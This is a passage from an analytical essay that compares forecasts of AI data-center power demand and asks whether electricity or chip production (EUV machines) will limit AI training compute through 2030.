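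RAND's growth rate produces 140 GW in this table but 327 GW in RAND's report, mainly because of the first year. Epoch AI and EPRI start with 10 GW and apply five years of growth. RAND's projection adds 10 GW in 2025 alone, for a total of about 21 GW according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Growth from 21 to 327 GW over the next five years is 73% a year, only slightly more than the 70% behind the 140 GW figure. The higher starting point therefore explains nearly all of the gap, which equals about a year and a half of growth.

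The 100 GW estimate based on spending also looks low. Epoch AI and EPRI described it as 10 GW of existing capacity plus 14 GW of additions in 2025, with additions rising 40% a year through 2029. Those figures add up to 163 GW, or 119 GW if 2025 additions are only 10 GW. Replacing old chips would reduce the total somewhat.

Growth in 2025 was faster than either study expected. The chips sold by the end of that year needed about 30 GW at full load, according to the Epoch AI estimate described earlier, compared with RAND's 21 GW and the 16 or 17 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI's growth rates imply. But RAND's projection requires about 135 GW of new capacity in 2030 alone, which would cost about $5 trillion at Epoch AI and EPRI's estimate of $371 billion for roughly 10 GW. Investors could refuse to fund RAND's projected 327 GW even if the electricity were available.

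### DeepSeek and the failed forecast of 1999

RAND's report came out in the same month that the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model. DeepSeek's earlier model V3 had matched or beaten Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, and needed only about 3 MW. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) included a note, added shortly before publication, that such innovations could push electricity demand below previous expectations. If every developer reduced training compute by as much and didn't use the savings to train larger models, RAND's 8 GW training run would need less than 1 GW.

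Epoch AI and EPRI replied that developers had always put the computing power they saved to further use. Over the previous decade, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result in language modeling by about two-thirds each year, yet training compute had grown about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's tenfold saving equals about two years of that progress. After R1 appeared, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the think tank CSIS also expected sudden jumps in efficiency.

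The energy analyst Amory Lovins made a broader case against the forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), arguing that they repeated an earlier mistake. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Top officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins wrote that data centers' share of US electricity had risen only from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024, and that AI accounted for little of that. He expected AI's energy efficiency to keep quadrupling roughly every year, so a power plant that needs 20 to 30 years to recover its cost would do so only if the use of AI grew exponentially for decades.

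Lovins also distrusted developers' requests to utilities for power. By February 2025, large customers in Texas had asked for 99 GW of new power, up from 41 GW a year earlier. London Economics International (2025) found that developers have an incentive to file requests in several places for the same data center. The consultancy added up forecasts covering 77% of the US power market and, as the American Public Power Association reported, calculated that they would require 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that has raised concerns about data centers, commissioned the study, but the argument is sound because data centers can't use power without chips. The argument weakens the utilities' forecasts more than RAND's, because RAND started with chips and didn't rely on requests for power.

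The slow growth of national electricity use is weaker evidence than Lovins suggested. By his own figures, AI used only about 3.3 GW worldwide in 2023, and a quantity that small can double several times before it shows up clearly in national totals. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that US data centers used more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8% of the total. That is a modest increase, but in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), EPRI projects a share of 9 to 17% by 2030, a range 60% higher than its previous one. However, EPRI's scenarios rely partly on announced plans, which Lovins doubts.

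Epoch AI and EPRI agree with Lovins about efficiency more than the argument suggests. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms and gains of 30 to 40% from chips multiply to Lovins' figure of about fourfold a year. They disagree about whether demand for AI will grow even faster. The record so far supports Epoch AI and EPRI, but it comes from a period when clusters were much cheaper. xAI's cluster in Memphis, one of the largest, cost an estimated $7 billion, and by 2030 a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions. Epoch AI and EPRI conceded that fourfold growth must end "almost certainly by the 2030s". They also left open whether larger models would earn enough to justify the expense, which past reinvestment of efficiency savings can't show.

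Efficiency gains also make electricity less of a limit on AI. If a developer's power supply stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still let it do the equivalent of about four times as much training each year. A power shortage would slow the development of the most capable models but not stop it, and developers with much smaller sites could reproduce the leaders' results a few years later.

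Lovins said the AI industry's biggest challenge was finding enough electricity soon enough. He proposed building solar power near data centers and briefly cutting their consumption when the grid is under strain. He worried most that other customers would have to pay for power plants that AI companies no longer needed.

### Spreading a training run, or pooling the chips

Two other Epoch AI studies from 2025 examined how developers might get past a power limit at a single site. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run, larger than RAND's 8 GW, spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need a little over 800 MW on average, less than the planned full capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas.

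Developers had already begun to split training runs on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that leading models would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, since long distances make training less efficient and require a lot of new fiber-optic cable.

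Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked what the US government could achieve by pooling the country's AI chips. At its peak, the Apollo program cost 0.8% of US economic output, and the same share today would be about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2e29 FLOP. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. They concluded that a national project could complete a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027, while Epoch AI's 2024 study had expected a run of that size in 2030. Pooling the chips without extra spending would save about a year.

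Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW. New gas plants planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 GW, and the government could speed up construction with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. They therefore expected chips to run short before power. But 7.4 GW is probably too low. In ordinary servers, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 GW, so the estimate depends on chips becoming roughly five times as efficient. Epoch AI's 2024 formula, with three years of chip improvement and a 100-day run, gives about 23 GW for the same computation. At 23 GW, the project would need far more power than the new gas plants could supply, and would probably have to spread the run over many sites.

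Berg and Ho neither recommended such a project nor predicted one. They also doubted that money and electricity would be enough. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to act but would cut off most of the chips. Developers would still need time for smaller test runs before training a model 500 times larger than any before.

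## From power to chips as the expected limit: December 2025 to November 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit training before chips did, and SemiAnalysis thought data centers already limited AI more than chips did. By March 2026 both had moved away from these views. They still expected power shortages, but thought companies could get around them by paying more and getting electricity from less conventional sources. SemiAnalysis now expected chips to be the main limit.

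### Why a power shortage might cost months, not years

Pessimists often point to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, had toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there took electricity for granted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that cheaper and more abundant power would help China win the AI race. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) is less pessimistic about the United States. It notes that American power supply barely grew for four decades, but that electricity prices stayed roughly flat after inflation for the last two. If Americans had wanted much more power and been unable to build it, prices should have risen.

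Epoch AI again argued mainly that electricity costs little compared with chips. In the leading data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so electricity would still cost much less than chips even if its price tripled. Epoch AI therefore expected power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction times.

Gas is the largest new source in this argument. GE Vernova planned to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens planned 22 GW a year through 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Together they would produce more than 200 GW for customers worldwide by 2030. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If the US gets the same shares of their turbines, it will receive about 70 GW from 2026 to 2030. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves under 60 GW for all American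 customers. To power 100 GW of AI mainly with gas, AI companies would have to buy turbines intended for other customers, or manufacturers would have to expand further. Epoch AI thinks both are possible.

Developers can also buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines. These can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants, but small simple-cycle turbines arrive in 18 to 24 months, compared with 36 to 48 for large combined-cycle ones. In the extreme case, a 122-day project, xAI rented turbines and ran some before it had permits. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods.

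The US installed 40 GW of solar power in 2024. Five more years at that rate would add 200 GW, but Epoch AI counts only about 40 GW of that as useful to data centers. Off-grid solar sites could in theory supply far more, but they need a lot of land (2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan), and Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center run mainly on solar.

The remaining option needs few new power plants. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of the year, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a study that found the grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The study spreads the cuts over about 85 hours, so data centers would reduce their use by roughly a quarter during those hours. A 1% cut would make room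 for 126 GW.

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* compares training to a continuous industrial process, which suggests that interruptions would be costly. Epoch AI replies that large training runs already stop when chips fail, and operators cope. Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. But nobody has tried this at a scale close to 76 GW, and companies may resist. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed that data centers accept power cuts in emergencies in return for lower charges, and that participation become compulsory if too few volunteered. Technology companies and data center owners objected.

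The argument also depends on how fast demand grows. In December 2025, Epoch AI expected AI in the US to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and treated 100 GW as an aggressive case. By July 2026, Ostrovsky said current trends would lead to 100 GW. But if the US had between half and three-quarters of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would need to grow only 35 to 46% a year to reach 100 GW five years later. At the recent pace of doubling every year, American AI would pass 100 GW in 2028, before many of the planned turbines arrive. Epoch AI makes a good case that the US can supply 100 GW by 2030, but a much weaker case that it can keep up with annual doubling.

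### Patel's limit: the machines that make chips

Dylan Patel makes the most detailed case for chips as the limit in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview. Patel founded SemiAnalysis and was the lead author of its 2024 article on data centers. He thinks that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

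He starts with the silicon wafers needed for 1 GW of Rubin chips, Nvidia's 2026 generation. The main processors take about 55,000 wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Other chips and memory bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

**2 million passes ÷ (75 per hour × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 machines**

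Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines working for a year. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of the machines in early 2026. ASML could make about 70 that year, 80 the next and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. These could produce 200 GW of AI chips a year, measured as IT power, if chipmakers used none of them for phones, personal computers or anything else. The estimate doesn't account for the machines getting faster.

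ASML can't easily speed up production of its EUV machines. It depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, including the German optics company Zeiss, which Patel thinks has fewer than 1,000 people working on the machines' mirrors. About $1.2 billion worth of EUV machines supports a $50 billion data center. Patel considers generators simple to make by comparison. Sixteen manufacturers were already selling gas-fired equipment for data centers. The options include ship engines, fuel cells and converted jet engines. He expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to use on-site generation.

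Like Epoch AI, Patel argues that developers can afford expensive electricity. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis' 2024 example, in which each H100 in a cluster used about 12 cents of electricity an hour. Some AI developers were renting H100s for up to $2.40 an hour in early 2026, so an extra ten cents would hardly matter. Patel said a power plant could cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of a combined-cycle plant, and still add only a few cents to the hourly cost of an H100.

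There was evidence of a chip shortage by then. According to Patel, TSMC told Google that it could supply only 5 to 10% more chips than planned for 2026, and Google bought Nvidia GPUs partly because it couldn't get enough of its own chips to fill its data centers. But he also mentioned construction delays at Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and called labor a "humongous" constraint. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, and building 100 GW at once with the same methods would take around 400,000.

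Patel's limit on chip production is higher than any of the forecasts require. Even RAND's projection would need only about 135 GW of new capacity in 2030, a little over half of what the EUV machines could support, including cooling and other overhead. If chipmakers got close to 200 GW a year, power might well run short first. Data centers for that many chips would need 240 to 260 GW of new supply every year, while the large turbine manufacturers were heading for an output of about 60 GW a year. Patel expects other generators to add hundreds of gigawatts in total by 2030, and estimates that batteries and backup plants could free another 200 GW on the American grid, but together these might cover only a few years at that pace. He has shown that chip production is harder to expand than power, but not that it will stop growth first.

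If chips are scarcer than power, China's electricity is less of an advantage. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 10 GW by the end of 2027, while Chinese developers were expanding much more slowly. He thinks the US will pull further ahead if AI starts to bring in enormous revenue within a few years. If progress takes until around 2035, or American investments disappoint, he thinks China will have time to build its own chip industry and might overtake the US. He added that forecasts for 2035 are very uncertain. Epoch AI likewise thinks that chips would hold China back even if its power were unlimited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a study of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

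Aschenbrenner's fear that a power shortage would push American data centers to the Gulf states also looks less pressing. Patel estimates that over 70% of AI data centers are still in the United States, although construction is speeding up in countries such as Malaysia and India. Less reassuringly, it seems power shortages would give governments and safety researchers only a few extra months to prepare for very capable AI.

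### Delays on the grid

A data center that can pay for electricity may still not get a grid connection. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck — it's energy production*, the business scholar Juan Arismendi-Zambrano described the shortage as a set of local bottlenecks. Large AI campuses grow faster than the grid around them and faster than governments can approve upgrades, even in countries with enough electricity overall.

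RAND published two studies of this problem in 2026. One, *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites*, examined 22 American locations, 17 of them belonging to the Department of Energy. Most had only moderate potential. The best were OpenAI's Stargate site and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri.

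The other study, from June, started with 66 barriers to expanding the power supply and selected 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. RAND estimated how much reforms could add to capacity.

| Reform | Additional US capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster interconnection | 65 to 130 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11 to 106 GW |
| Faster permits | 16 to 54 GW |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0 to 7 GW |
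| Total | 92 to 297 GW |

Interconnection has the highest minimum because much of the grid's connection capacity goes unused. A new solar farm could share an existing gas plant's connection, for example, and avoid waiting for a full study. Even the low-end total for all the reforms, 92 GW, is close to the 100 GW that AI might need, but homes, factories and other data centers would compete for it. RAND got the total by adding up the four rows, although it warned that faster permits achieve little if projects then wait for a connection. The gain could be below 92 GW if only some of the reforms succeed. At the high end, over a third of the total comes from backup and on-site generation, much of which would run mainly in emergencies. RAND's estimates therefore support Epoch AI's view that the US could find enough power, but only if regulators act quickly.

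Electricity prices give mixed evidence of a shortage. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blamed the grid operator's demand forecasts more than actual use. In Texas, which has also attracted many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices, prices rose by close to the national average.

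The clearest case of a project running into trouble over power in 2026 was in Britain. Microsoft had agreed to lease computing capacity at a data center that Nscale planned to build in Loughton, northeast of London, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The data center was due to open in 2027, but Nscale learned that the site wouldn't have enough power until the 2030s. Microsoft withdrew in October, which left the project without its only announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment, so the power delay may not have been the reason. Nscale remained committed to the £2 billion project, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

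Delays seem to be common across the industry. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) says that up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could be late. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's prediction that only 50 to 60% of planned capacity would come online. But Martucci also blames local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment, which plentiful electricity would not solve. Total capacity can still grow quickly even when many announced projects fail.

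### What had been built by November 2026

The largest sites show fewer signs of delay. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first on November 6, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's campus in Abilene had 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its other late-2026 estimate for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, would put that site first, but the two estimates for Colossus 2 differ by less than this margin of error.

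| Forecast | Predicted | Built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster in 2026 | 1 GW | 1.04 GW at New Carlisle |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster in 2028 | 10 GW | 2.26 GW at the largest planned site |
| Epoch AI: largest campus by 2030 | 1 to 5 GW | Low end reached in 2026 |
| RAND: one training run at one site by 2028 | 1 GW | A large enough site in 2026 |
| RAND: all AI data centers at the end of 2025 | 21 GW | About 30 GW |

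Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was accurate for both power and computing capacity. He expected a cluster equivalent to 1 million H100s, and Colossus 2 is equivalent to nearly 1.5 million. Epoch AI predicted in late 2025 that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million during 2026, so at least one of the largest projects kept to its expected schedule.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 looks much too high. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The gap is smaller for computing capacity, because chips have become more efficient and he assumed they wouldn't. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by early 2028, over a third of the 10 million he expected.

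The planned sites also imply slower growth than the recent trend. If the record for IT power at one site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the time the Wisconsin campus is complete. The planned sites would raise it from 1,037 to 2,263 MW over that period, which means doubling only every 16 months. But Epoch AI lists a project only after construction has started, and developers can now finish a large site in under two years, so someone could still begin a bigger one in time for 2028. At the ten-month pace, the largest site would pass 8 GW in spring 2029 and 10 GW that summer. At the 16-month pace, it would reach 8 GW in late 2030 and 10 GW in 2031.

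If growth slows, power may not be the cause. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But its later case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

The size of the largest site is also a poor measure of the largest training run. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, even if no network connects them. Several companies may also share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and Musk's own company as users of Colossus 2. Recent leading models took around 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Ostrovsky. One gigawatt of H100s at 40% utilization could do that much computation in about five days. The 1 GW site that RAND projected arrived about two years early,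 but that doesn't mean anyone has used a whole gigawatt for one training run.

A developer can also spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate project to exceed 9 GW by 2029 across Abilene and six other American sites. That would be enough power for RAND's 8 GW training run a year before RAND's date, but OpenAI would have to divert nearly all of that capacity from its users and other research.
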